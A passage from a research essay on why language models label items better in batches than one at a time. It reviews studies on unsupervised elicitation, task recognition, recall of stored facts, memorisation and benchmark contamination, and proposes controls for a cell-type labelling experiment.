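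A set of labels can also be coherent because it follows a real but irrelevant distinction. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B can judge if statements about politics are factually correct. It uses several methods that need no correct labels for the task, including one similar to internal coherence maximisation that uses less compute, in which the model repeatedly labels items using its own earlier answers as examples. Every kind of method except one, which combined many separate readings of the model's internal states, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

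The repeated-labelling method did avoid a similar mistake on online comments, where most other methods tended to label toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. A distraction seems to do more harm when it is more noticeable to the model. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

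These errors are hard to catch. Researchers use such methods when they have no correct labels, so they can't check whether a neat division of the items is the one they wanted.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Unlabelled items could help a model in two ways. The model may use them to form a category it didn't have before, which researchers call task learning, or to identify which of the many tasks it can already do is wanted, which they call task recognition. A person who has never heard of heraldry but works out a way to divide the flags on a page is learning a task. Someone who realises after a few flags that "busy" refers to the number of colours, not to how often people fly them, is recognising one.

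Examples with random labels can help to tell these apart, because they show the model what the items and labels look like but not which label goes with which item. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min and colleagues, 2022) found that such examples could still improve a model's answers. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the tasks that Wen and colleagues had used. Examples with random labels closed between 53 and 93 per cent of the gap between giving no examples and many with correct labels. When the task was to choose the better of two replies, a single example with a random label gave a score within a point of the score with correct labels.

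Task recognition therefore accounts for more than half of the benefit on these tasks. On the mathematics solutions, accuracy was about 61 per cent with random labels and about 68 per cent with correct ones. Repeated labelling and a check for contradictions closed most of the remaining gap, raising the share of the benefit recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent across tasks. This extra gain isn't necessarily task learning, since sensible labels also make it clearer which familiar distinction the examples follow.

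Larger training sets showed the limits of unlabelled items most clearly. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 items to 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. The methods without correct labels mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to near-random answers. The researchers suggest that large training sets teach the model something new, while small ones mostly bring out what it already knows.

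Task recognition doesn't explain everything, though. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the model did worse with randomly labelled examples than with no examples, but labels from one round of its own predictions worked as well as correct labels. Wen and colleagues also added random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as their method's labels. When each set was used as examples in a prompt, the method's labels led to more accurate answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method's errors agree with the model's understanding of the task, whereas random errors make the task harder to recognise.

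*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same advantage for coherent labels when models predict the opinions of people from different countries. On one survey, labels from internal coherence maximisation led to 71.7 per cent accuracy and correct labels to 71.2. The method raised accuracy a great deal for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. We would expect such uneven results if the method mainly brings out what a model has already learned about each country.

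Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) treat these methods as ways of finding the set of labels that takes the fewest bits to describe, given what the model expects. A set with a joint probability of 1 in 32 takes 5 bits, while a less probable set, at 1 in 1,024, takes 10. They prove that preferring short descriptions gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when the model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that produced the true labels. They write that the supervised signal "is already embedded in the pretrained prior", meaning the expectations the model acquired in its original training.

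Some of the gains in Wen and colleagues' experiments may be due to the formatting of the prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts ended with an unnecessary space, after which Llama models tend to write a number instead of a word. In their own experiments, the model was about 75 per cent accurate when it judged the blog posts separately, compared with about 65 per cent in the original study, which left much less room for improvement.

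The check for contradictions also revealed some of the answers on TruthfulQA. For example, the proposed answers to a question about the largest European city that doesn't host its country's government include London, Rome and Moscow. These contradict one another, but because all are false, the check required the model to give them the same label. A model that could identify London as wrong could then reject the rest without any information about them.

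Finally, the method was hard to reproduce. Using the published code and the same settings, Shrivastava and colleagues saw label accuracy on pairs of replies rise to about 75 per cent and then fall to 46 per cent before the search had labelled 256 items. They had no such trouble with the simpler methods, whose results are better evidence that a model can improve its answers without correct labels.

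### Reviewing answers in batches

A model can also answer questions separately and use the batch only to check the answers. In *Batch-of-Thought*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) have one copy of a model answer questions one at a time. Another copy then reads four or eight questions with their answers and reasoning, decides which ones need another attempt, and suggests improvements. They compare this with the same procedure when the second copy reviews one answer at a time.

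With GPT-4o and questions in their original order, batch review improved accuracy on all six tests, by a relative average of 3.87 per cent, or about 2.6 percentage points. This average uses the better batch size for each test. Batches of four throughout would give 3.2 per cent, and batches of eight 3.1. The improvement on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was just statistically significant (p = .048), while the one on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, was not (p = .324). With another model, Qwen3, single answers without review were better than batch review on two of the six tests.

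The best batch size differed between tasks. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 45.9 per cent with single reviews to 48.8 in batches of two or four questions, then fell to 45.6 in batches of sixteen. Yang, Jia and colleagues attribute the fall partly to shorter reasoning and partly to the mixture of biology, physics and chemistry in the larger batches. Spam detection, where the messages are similar, was most accurate in batches of sixteen, at 92.1 per cent compared with 85.4 for single reviews.

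Batch review also did slightly worse where an answer depends on exact derivation. On MMLU, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points in the humanities but lowered it by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.1 in the sciences. The researchers suggest that several answers with the same mistake can seem to confirm one another. The differences are small, and results vary by subject. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points in high-school mathematics but rose by 1.4 in high-school statistics.

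The two examples that Yang, Jia and colleagues describe in detail involve elimination and comparison more than learning a category. In the first example, two questions described the same people, Betty and Mary. One question asked who knew that vaccines don't cause autism, and the other asked who believed that they do. The model had answered "Mary" to both, and the reviewing copy could detect that both answers couldn't be right. In the second example, an answer about chemistry stood out beside three well-argued answers because it gave no explanation.

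The result that looks most like learning from a batch comes from a test of whether online sellers are fraudulent. Reviewing sellers in batches raised accuracy from 69.3 to 74.0 per cent, and grouping similar sellers together raised it to 76.8. A price or an email address may look suspicious until the model sees that many sellers of the same goods have similar ones. But grouping also makes direct comparison easier, so even this result doesn't show that the model formed a new idea of what a fraudulent seller is.

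### One cell of each type

A model has little opportunity to learn this way from CellPuzzles. Each batch contains only one cell of each type, so it can't show how much cells of one type vary or where the boundaries between types lie. The model can still see how the types in the batch differ, but that is comparison rather than this kind of learning.

There is also little about the task for the model to recognise, because the prompt for a single cell already states the task and lists all the possible names, and o1 has had extensive training in following instructions. GPT-4o, the model most similar to o1 in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, gained less than three points from unlabelled examples and 2.3 points from seeing cells in a batch. Task recognition may explain a gain of that size, but it can hardly explain o1's gap of 18 to 26 points.

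## How companion items can help a model recall what it has stored

Elimination, comparison and learning from unlabelled items all use the batch as evidence. More simply, the other items may help the model recall an association already stored in its weights. Someone who can't identify a green flag with a red disc may remember that it is Bangladesh's when they see Japan's, because they once read about the two together. The Japanese flag contains no information about Bangladesh, but it helps them recall a fact they already knew.

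If companion cells act as reminders, the model succeeds in the batch by retrieving what it has stored, as Fang and colleagues' own phrase about latent knowledge suggests. Their argument assumes that a stored association would also have produced the right label in the isolated condition, but that condition removes the companion cells that would remind the model of it.

### Storing a fact and producing it

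Models often fail to express what they have stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as existing when some function of a model's internal states ranks possible answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In all three models tested, scores based on internal states showed more knowledge than scores based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, study the same problem without looking inside the model, so they can include commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. They test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the original text up to the word before the answer and letting it continue, or by ending the same passage with a direct question. They test whether it can recall the fact by asking four questions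 without the passage. Two ask for the venue, and two give the venue and ask for the band. The model responds eight times to each prompt, and more than half of its responses must be right.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. A model can therefore get a fact right in one setting and wrong in another with no change in what it has stored, which contradicts the assumption behind the cell argument.

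The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. Still, the failures look like trouble accessing stored facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular ones, but it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the stored obscure facts and 84.6 per cent of the stored popular ones.

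The markers of rare cell types could be equally hard to recall. Textbooks also tend to name a cell type and then list its genes, while a labelling task requires the model to name the type from its genes, and models recall facts less reliably in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse.

However, this disadvantage disappeared when the models could choose from a list of answers, and the cell study provided such a list in both conditions. The names on the list are themselves reminders. If "distal convoluted tubule" is among the options, a model hardly needs another cell as a cue for kidneys. Companion cells therefore add less as reminders than they would if the model had to produce the names itself.

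### Reminders that the model writes itself

Reasoning before answering also helps recall. In models built to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not stored. None of these facts requires several steps to work out, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. They also cite a concurrent study, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the effect to extra computation and to priming, in which facts the model has just written make others easier to produce.

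When o1 works through eleven cells, it writes about many related cell types, and a note about one stretch of a kidney tubule may help it recall the markers of the next. This is probably the most plausible way for a batch to act as a cue. The gene lists alone don't seem to be enough. GPT-4o had the same companion cells in its prompt and was only six points behind o1 on single cells, but it gained almost nothing from the batch. If recall explains o1's gain, most of the useful reminders must have come from its own reasoning.

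### Reminders and hints

A cue that reminds a model of an answer is hard to tell apart from one that helps it guess. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer to a trivia question and let them write the rest. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on English questions. A random first token made the models less accurate, so the benefit depended on the token being the right one. But as Sok and colleagues point out, someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can guess Paris without having known it.

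To separate the two effects, they paired questions that had the same type of answer, and tested each question separately with the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. A question whose answer is Paris might get "P" and then the "L" of London. They chose questions for which the right token was not among the model's likely candidates, and matched the two tokens so that the model gave them about equal probability. If the token were only a hint, a model should continue from both with equal confidence. The four models in this test were more confident after the right token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

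So the models had stored something about answers they were not close to producing. The effect is modest, though, and the wrong token was just as likely to make a model change its answer. Llama 3.1 8B dropped its original answer in 74 per cent of cases after the right token and 78 per cent after the wrong one.

An obvious proximal tubule cell may help a model recall which genes mark the neighbouring cell types, but it also rules out one name for the other cells. If accuracy rises when the right companion cells are added, the rise does not show which of these happened.

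Asking the same question many times is another way to look for stored knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B had corrected some of its errors when given the first token. Without that cue, but with written reasoning, it found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77 per cent of those errors. This is useful evidence for open questions, where lucky guesses are rare. But with a list of eleven cell types, random guessing would produce the right name at least once in 16 attempts 78 per cent of the time, so researchers would have to check whether the right name comes up more often than the wrong ones.

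### Examples that bring back a dataset

Companion items can also help a model recall text word for word. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the first part of an item from one of four well-known datasets and asked for the rest. The prompt also included up to 200 other complete items from the same dataset. With no other items, GPT-4 reproduced 11 to 16.5 per cent of the items exactly or almost exactly, depending on the dataset. With 100 or 200, it reproduced 24 to 75 per cent. Removing the labels from the added items made little difference on three of the four datasets.

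This resembles a batch of unlabelled cells, but the examples also showed GPT-4 how the items are written. In one dataset, the first sentence of an item is "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and the second is "Pete is very successful". Someone who has read 25 complete pairs like this has a good chance of guessing the second sentence without having seen it before. Some of what Golchin and colleagues count as memorisation may therefore be GPT-4 inferring a pattern from the prompt.

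Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure, contextual memorisation, that would separate memorisation from inference. It requires training one model on data that include a particular string and another on the same data without it. The second model's error on the string falls as the model learns the language, then rises as it starts to memorise other strings. The lowest error it reaches shows how well a model can predict the string from the rest of the data. The first model counts as having memorised the string only once its error drops below that level.

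Suppose a model's error on a German paragraph falls no lower than 2.0 when the model trains only on other German texts, but falls to 0.5 when it also trains on the paragraph itself. The fall to 2.0 comes from learning German, so only the further fall counts as memorisation. The score is that further fall divided by the lowest error without the paragraph, (2.0 − 0.5)/2.0, or .75. "Context" here means the patterns of the language in the training data, not the other text in a prompt.

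Applying this measure to Golchin and colleagues' result would require a second GPT-4 trained without the dataset. The likely outcome for cells is easier to predict. A model that had never seen a particular cell's gene list could still have learned from textbooks that UMOD marks the thick ascending limb, so a correct label would hardly count as memorised. By this strict definition, Fang and colleagues are right that the models do more than retrieve memorised associations, but that would also be true when a model labels a single cell. The cue explanation uses a wider sense of stored associations that includes textbook knowledge.

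### Memorised passages in different surroundings

In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the guessing problem by using long, exact continuations. They gave three models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each of 50,000 web text passages and calculated the probability of the next 32. Before each passage, they put nothing in the empty condition, the most similar document from a collection of about 68,000 in the relevant condition, and the least similar document in the irrelevant condition.

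A passage counts as extractable if the natural logarithm of this probability is above −16. That threshold is a probability of about one in nine million for the whole passage, or an average of 61 per cent for each token. Satvaty and colleagues set it low to include borderline cases.

Most passages that were extractable in one condition were extractable in all three, especially with longer openings. Readers can calculate how many passages each model lost and gained when the relevant document came first from the published totals and overlaps.

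| Opening | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 28 lost, 7 gained | 22 lost, 9 gained | 7 lost, 7 gained |
| 64 tokens | 23 lost, 26 gained | 32 lost, 24 gained | 17 lost, 11 gained |
| 128 tokens | 24 lost, 37 gained | 22 lost, 32 gained | 16 lost, 12 gained |

Satvaty and colleagues write that context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it. When the context consists of relevant documents, this is clear only for the shortest openings. With the longest openings, the three models together lost 62 of the about 1,800 passages that were extractable without context, and gained 81 others.

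Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold, but a few were large. When the preceding text included a question about a word for someone who loves silence, the probability Llama gave to the continuation of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" rose about 250,000-fold. The question seems to have reminded the model of the poem, because the opening lines are about quietness and silence. In another published example, however, the continuation repeats sentences from the opening, so the model could have copied them.

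These results give the cue explanation limited support. Surrounding text can help a model recall some of what it has stored, but it can also block recall of other things, and the two effects nearly cancel out. o1's results on the cells were far more one-sided, with a net gain of 260 out of 991. Companion cells are admittedly more like the item than a loosely related document is, and GPT-4's large gains came from items in the same dataset. But those gains may come as much from showing the model what the items look like as from helping it recall what it has stored.

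### When a batch reveals the test

Companion items can also reveal what kind of test a model is taking. A single statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" could appear in many contexts, but a list of 44 such statements is clearly a personality questionnaire. A model trained on text about these questionnaires may then answer a statement differently when it appears in the list.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how familiar 21 models were with four published questionnaires. The models matched statements to the traits they measure very well, with an average F1 score of .94 out of 1. This score combines the share of correct matches the models found with the share of their matches that were correct, and random guessing among five traits would give about .2. The models were worse at recalling the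 wording. When the researchers hid the key word in a statement, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, although GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time.

The models also had to write out statements given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. On average, their versions were no closer in meaning to the real statements than a generic definition of the trait was (similarity of .31 compared with .32). Most models therefore seem to know what the questionnaires measure without having memorised them. GPT-5 is an exception, with a similarity of .56.

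Matching statements with traits is weak evidence of familiarity, because anyone who understands the word "talkative" can connect it with extraversion. The same problem affects a comparison by Song, Choi and colleagues (2025). *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares established questionnaires with replies to realistic requests for advice, which most of the same researchers had linked to the same traits in an earlier study by testing people. The models' average F1 score for recognising the trait was between .69 and .83 on the four established questionnaires, but only .09 on the replies. The models also gave similar scores to questionnaire items that measure the same trait, but were not consistent in this way in the probabilities they assigned to the replies.

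The established items are better known than the realistic cases, and also plainer. One realistic case, about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend, is related to agreeableness but never mentions it. A program that only compares the meanings of sentences matched 77 to 81 per cent of the established items with the right trait, but at most 26 per cent of the replies, so the text itself accounts for much of the difference.

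Song and colleagues therefore rewrote 84 established items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the trait explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's scores with the original items and 24 per cent with the rewritten ones. On a questionnaire about values, the share fell from 53 to 43 per cent, which may be due to chance (p = .078).

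Plain wording therefore appears to make the answers more consistent, but rewriting an item also makes it unfamiliar. A comparison with new items that are as plain as the old ones is missing. If models answered the new items just as consistently, familiarity with the published tests would not matter much.

In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models' answers became more socially desirable as more questionnaire items shared a prompt. Perhaps a longer list makes the test easier to recognise, and training has taught the models to present themselves well on such tests. A model that has already given a few flattering answers may also keep its later answers consistent with them.

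Later work confirms that splitting a questionnaire across several prompts changes the answers, but it doesn't establish why. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 items as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. With five of the models and 30 employee profiles, they compared putting all the items in one prompt with splitting them across three or twelve prompts. With three prompts, the average standardised difference from the single-prompt answers was between 0.24 and 0.35, depending on the model. With twelve, the average difference reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick.

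The smaller differences may be partly noise, since repeating the same prompt with 100 profiles produced an average difference of about 0.09, and with 30 profiles it would be nearer 0.16. The larger differences are well above that. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not test whether the answers also became less flattering in smaller batches, and they had told the models not to adjust their answers for social desirability.

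In tests of whether models could recite the items, none reproduced more than 4.7 per cent of them, and models that recalled more did not give more human-like answers. Word-for-word memory is therefore unlikely to explain how closely a model's answers resemble people's, but a model can recognise a work-engagement survey without being able to recite it.

In questionnaires, companion items can change an answer without adding information about the item being answered. The parallel with cells is limited, because even a prompt with a single cell states the task explicitly.

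### What would count against recall

A model that answers wrongly about a single cell may still have stored the association, and the other items in a batch may help it recall the answer. But someone could give this explanation for any success in a batch, so it is useful only if some results would count against it.

The most direct test would be to add the main marker genes of every candidate cell type to both prompts, so that the model has much less to recall. If the gap stayed just as large, it would be hard to attribute to recall. If it closed, that would support the cue explanation, but less conclusively, because the marker lists would also make each cell easier to label and so reduce the need for elimination.

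The choice of companions could also help distinguish recall from elimination. A batch might include kidney cells whose types are not on the list of names, with a warning that some cells have no listed name. These cells could still prompt the model to recall kidney markers, but identifying them would not rule out any of the listed names. If they brought no benefit while cells with listed names did, elimination would be the better explanation.

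Companion cells might also improve accuracy without reminding the model of anything. If an assignment solver could match the model's accuracy in the batch using only the model's scores for the separate cells, a reminder would not be needed to explain the gain.

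## Experiments that separate the explanations

The table lists ten controls, including an assignment solver, that could help show where a joint-isolated gap comes from. It describes each control for a batch of cells and gives the result to expect if one explanation accounts for the whole gap. Comparison and learning from unlabelled items share a column because telling them apart would require batches with many cells of each type.

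| Control | Elimination | Comparison or learning from the batch | Recall | Format, wording or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a solver on the probabilities the model gives each cell alone | Solver matches joint accuracy | Joint stays ahead | Joint stays ahead | Joint stays ahead |
| Add names that fit no cell to both prompts, or allow repeats | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks somewhat | No change | No change |
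| Show all the cells but ask for one label, for each cell in turn | Gap shrinks, unless the model labels the others in its reasoning | No change | Gap shrinks if the model's own notes were the reminders | Gap shrinks |
| Replace the companions with cells whose types are not on the list, and say so | Gap closes | Gap mostly closes | Gap closes if the new cells are unrelated | No change |
| Give the companions' correct labels | Accuracy nears 100% | Accuracy rises less | Accuracy rises less | Little change |
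| Show one cell, but state that each name belongs to a different cell | Isolated accuracy hardly rises | Hardly rises | Hardly rises | Rises |
| Shuffle the cells and names several times | A hard cell does better after easy ones | Order matters little | A cell does better after related ones | Accuracy depends on position alone |
| Fix the amount of reasoning per cell | No change | No change | Gap shrinks if the model's own notes were the reminders | Gap shrinks |
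| Train on single cells as well as batches | No change | No change | No change | Gap closes in the trained models |
| Score invalid answers separately | No change | No change | No change | Gap shrinks among valid answers |

Fang and colleagues did not use a solver, swap the companions, ask for one label at a time, state the rule without companions or train on single cells. The closest they came to swapping the companions was removing the list of names altogether. They reported the average output length and the share of valid answers in each condition, but did not hold length fixed or calculate accuracy on valid answers alone.

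Other researchers have run controls similar to some of these on other tasks. Korikov and colleagues reshuffled their batches of passages, and Srivastava and colleagues tried to cap reasoning at 100 tokens, though the models often exceeded the cap. The control most similar to the solver is the fixed rule in *GEB-Bench*, which used only a model's separate labels and outperformed the joint prompt.

### Practical difficulties

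The solver needs a probability for every name, and OpenAI does not release these for o1. Researchers could instead label each cell twenty times and use the share of answers that each name receives. Asking the model how confident it is would take less compute but probably work much worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on ten-option questions and found that their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. If a model reports 95 per cent confidence for every cell, the solver has no basis for choosing which labels to change. Poor probabilities make the solver less accurate, which makes the part of the gap that matching can't explain look larger than it is.

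If the model is given the companions' correct labels and the list has exactly one name per cell, only one name is left for the last cell, so the model could label it without reading its genes. This version therefore tests only whether a model can eliminate names. To learn whether labelled companions help in any other way, researchers would have to add several unused names to the list.

Fang and colleagues removed the one-to-one rule and the companion cells at the same time, so it is useful to test a model that sees a single cell but is told the rule. The rule could help a little even without companions, since it implies that a rare cell type on the list is as likely as a common one. But any change of wording can affect accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the task instruction away from the sentence to be classified, all five models did worse on both sentence-classification tests,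 by 6 to 47 points. The same change made little difference on two reasoning tests, which are more like the cell task. Still, both conditions should use several wordings, so that the effect of a poor prompt is not mistaken for an effect of the companions.

The order of the names needs the same care. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often models gave their most common answer to a question across different versions of it. On factual questions, the rate was 94 per cent when they paraphrased the instruction and 49 per cent when they shuffled the options. The second figure is surprisingly low, and it is unclear whether they converted the letters back to the options. If they did not, a model that chose the same option after it moved from A to C would count as inconsistent. The simplest precaution for the cells is to use the same orders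 in both conditions.

The scoring method can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the five models to reason step by step about science questions. Average accuracy was 14 per cent when the scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, and 76 per cent when a program searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is". A study of joint and isolated prompts should therefore report accuracy with invalid answers counted as wrong, accuracy on valid answers alone, and the number of invalid answers in each condition.

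### Dividing a gap of 26 points

Suppose a model labels 47 per cent of 1,000 cells correctly when given them one at a time, and 73 per cent when given them in batches of ten. A solver that matches cells to labels using only the probabilities from the one-at-a-time prompts gets 62 per cent right. Matching can therefore account for 15 of the 26 points gained, because the solver has no other source of improvement. The other 11 could come from comparison between cells, recall, or differences in prompt format and length.

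Swapping the companions would help to divide these 11 points. In one new condition, the model sees each cell with nine stand-ins from other tissues and gives probabilities for that cell only. In another, it sees the nine real companions but again gives probabilities for one cell. The solver then finds the best matching in both cases. The results might be:

| Condition | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
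| Each cell alone, most probable name | 47% | |
| Each cell alone, solver | 62% | +15 |
| Each cell with stand-ins, solver | 66% | +4 |
| Each cell with its real companions, solver | 74% | +8 |
| All cells labelled in one prompt | 73% | −1 |

The 4 points come from having any other cells in the prompt, which makes the prompt longer and more like a batch, and may show which genes are active everywhere. The 8 points depend on the real companions, so they must come from comparison or specific reminders. Seeing the real companions could also let a model cross off names, but the solver has already done that in the rows above, so crossing off should add little. The last change is negative because the model matches names to cells slightly less well than the solver does.

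The 15 points are what matching *could* contribute. A model that matches badly might gain only 8 points that way and get the rest from its companions. The order of the steps can also change the division. If researchers showed the real companions first and then applied the solver, the companions might add 14 points instead of 12 and the solver 13 instead of 15, because a model that can already tell similar cells apart leaves fewer conflicts for the solver to resolve. It would be sensible to try both orders and report the range.

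### How certain is the difference?

The 11-point difference between the solver and the joint prompt amounts to 110 of the 1,000 cells. Suppose 210 cells are right only with the joint prompt and 100 only with the solver. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven is very unlikely to arise by chance. If all 1,000 cells were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 14 points.

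The cells in a batch are not independent, so a batch of ten contains less information than ten unrelated cells. Researchers usually account for this by resampling whole batches. They draw 100 batches at random, with replacement, from the 100 in the study, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the difference. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval.

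If the differences within a batch have a correlation of .2, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × .2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent cells. The interval then runs from about 5 to 17 points. This still excludes zero, but the interval around a difference of 4 points no longer would. The cell study's 991 cells also provide less information than 991 independent cells would, because they come from only 89 batches. If several batches came from one donor, it would be safer to resample donors.

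A fair comparison requires repeating each condition, which measures a different kind of uncertainty. Running the same 100 batches five times shows how much the model varies on those cells but adds no information about how it would do on others, so the runs shouldn't be treated as 500 separate batches. Researchers should average the runs for each batch before resampling, or keep all the runs of a batch together when they resample.

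### Removing what the model has stored

The controls so far leave the model's knowledge intact. Another approach is to make that knowledge useless and test what the model can still work out from the prompt.

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, separate memorisation from inference by changing the rules of arithmetic. They use nine rules, such as adding a secret constant to every result, reversing the digits or making the plus sign mean multiplication. With a constant of 5, 123 + 10 is 138. A program generates new questions from a random seed, so no model can have memorised the answers. The researchers tested each model on five sets of 405 questions.

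In the inductive setting, the model sees worked examples and has to find the rule. In the deductive setting, the prompt also states the rule. With no examples and no rule, models scored at most about 20 per cent, because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. GPT-5 scored 73.7 per cent with eight examples, 87.7 per cent with 512, and 83.7 per cent with only the rule. Most other models needed the rule much more. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.3 per cent with 512 examples and 71.4 per cent with only the rule.

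The models may have dismissed the strange examples as mistakes. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 14B sets of examples in which each followed a different rule. With 64 of these incoherent examples, the model fell back on ordinary arithmetic in 44.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 14.5 per cent when the examples followed one rule. So it did respond to the pattern, even when it could not work out the rule. A similar control for cells would give the companions incoherent gene lists, such as lists that mix genes from several cells. If these helped as much as real companions, the companions' content could hardly matter.

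Prior knowledge can also interfere with inference. Given eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 28.8 per cent when familiar operators had swapped meanings, but 96.4 per cent when letters replaced the operators, as in "5 A 4". Learning a new symbol is evidently much easier than overriding the meaning of a familiar one. Calling monocytes "T cells" would therefore be a poor test of whether a model can infer a label, because failure might only mean that the model could not ignore the term's usual meaning.

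These results show that some models can infer a rule they could not have memorised, but not that they do so with cells. Every example in the inductive setting comes with its answer, whereas the cells in a CellPuzzles batch have no labels. The deductive setting may be a closer parallel, because the cell prompt states the one-to-one rule and the model has to apply it. On *KOR-Bench*, which also tests how well models apply newly described rules, o1-preview scored 72.9 per cent and GPT-4o 58.0 per cent. A similar advantage could help explain why o1 gains so much more than GPT-4o from judging cells in a batch.

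### Disguised languages

Linguistics puzzles are more like a batch of cells, because the solver has to compare the examples with each other. A typical puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver works out the grammar from them. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and disguised the languages by exchanging letters. The disguises preserve the patterns needed to solve each puzzle. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" changes with the vowel before it, so the disguises exchange vowels only in ways that keep this pattern. With up to six disguises per puzzle, there were 6,995 questions.

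The best score was about 59 per cent on the original puzzles and 48 per cent, by GPT-5, on the disguised ones. Counting only the version of each question set on which GPT-5 did worst lowers its score to 29 per cent. This drop is partly due to chance, because taking the worst of several attempts lowers any score that varies randomly. To test whether the originals were easier, Khouja and colleagues built 500 sets by choosing one version of each puzzle at random. The score on the original puzzles was consistently near the top of the range of scores on these sets.

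Part of the loss may come from the strangeness of the text rather than from lost knowledge. In a trial with 172 people on six easier puzzles, the disguise lowered scores by 5.7 points, although the participants did not need to know the languages. Models that reason before answering lost 5.8 points on the same puzzles, so the easy puzzles provide little evidence that these models use a shortcut. The evidence is stronger for well-known languages, where the average loss was 59 points on each of two puzzles, one in Japanese and one in Finnish.

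Khouja and colleagues also tested models on five puzzles from 2025 that the Olympiad had not yet published. The disguise lowered scores on these about as much as on the published puzzles, although the answers could not have been in the models' training data. So the undisguised puzzles were probably easier because the models had learned something about the languages, which is memorisation only in the wide sense. Similarly, testing a model on cells sequenced after its training ended would rule out memory of those particular cells, but not of general facts such as UMOD being a marker of the thick ascending limb.

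An earlier test, *Linguini* (2024), found that Claude 3 Opus could still solve puzzles rewritten in a different script. But models had already done well on these puzzles, and a language may be easier to recognise when it is written in another alphabet than when its letters are exchanged.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, come closer to removing a companion item. They deleted one translated sentence from each of 53 puzzles, where possible the only one containing a word that some question needed. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, they removed the only example of *hoti* ("is"). They also tried deleting a sentence at random. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each shortened puzzle could still be solved, and in a separate test tried to solve it. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original.

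Majmudar and Filatova rightly do not treat this result as strong evidence of memory. A missing sentence usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, and in 14 of the 21 puzzles the score did not change, as we would expect if Gemini had already got the affected questions wrong. The score rose in the other seven, but each model tried each version only once, and in a puzzle with ten questions a rise from 70 to 90 per cent is only two answers. Repeated runs, scored only on the questions that needed the missing sentence, would be much more informative. In a cell experiment, researchers should likewise remove one companion at a time and look first at the cells most easily confused with it.

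### New names for old characters

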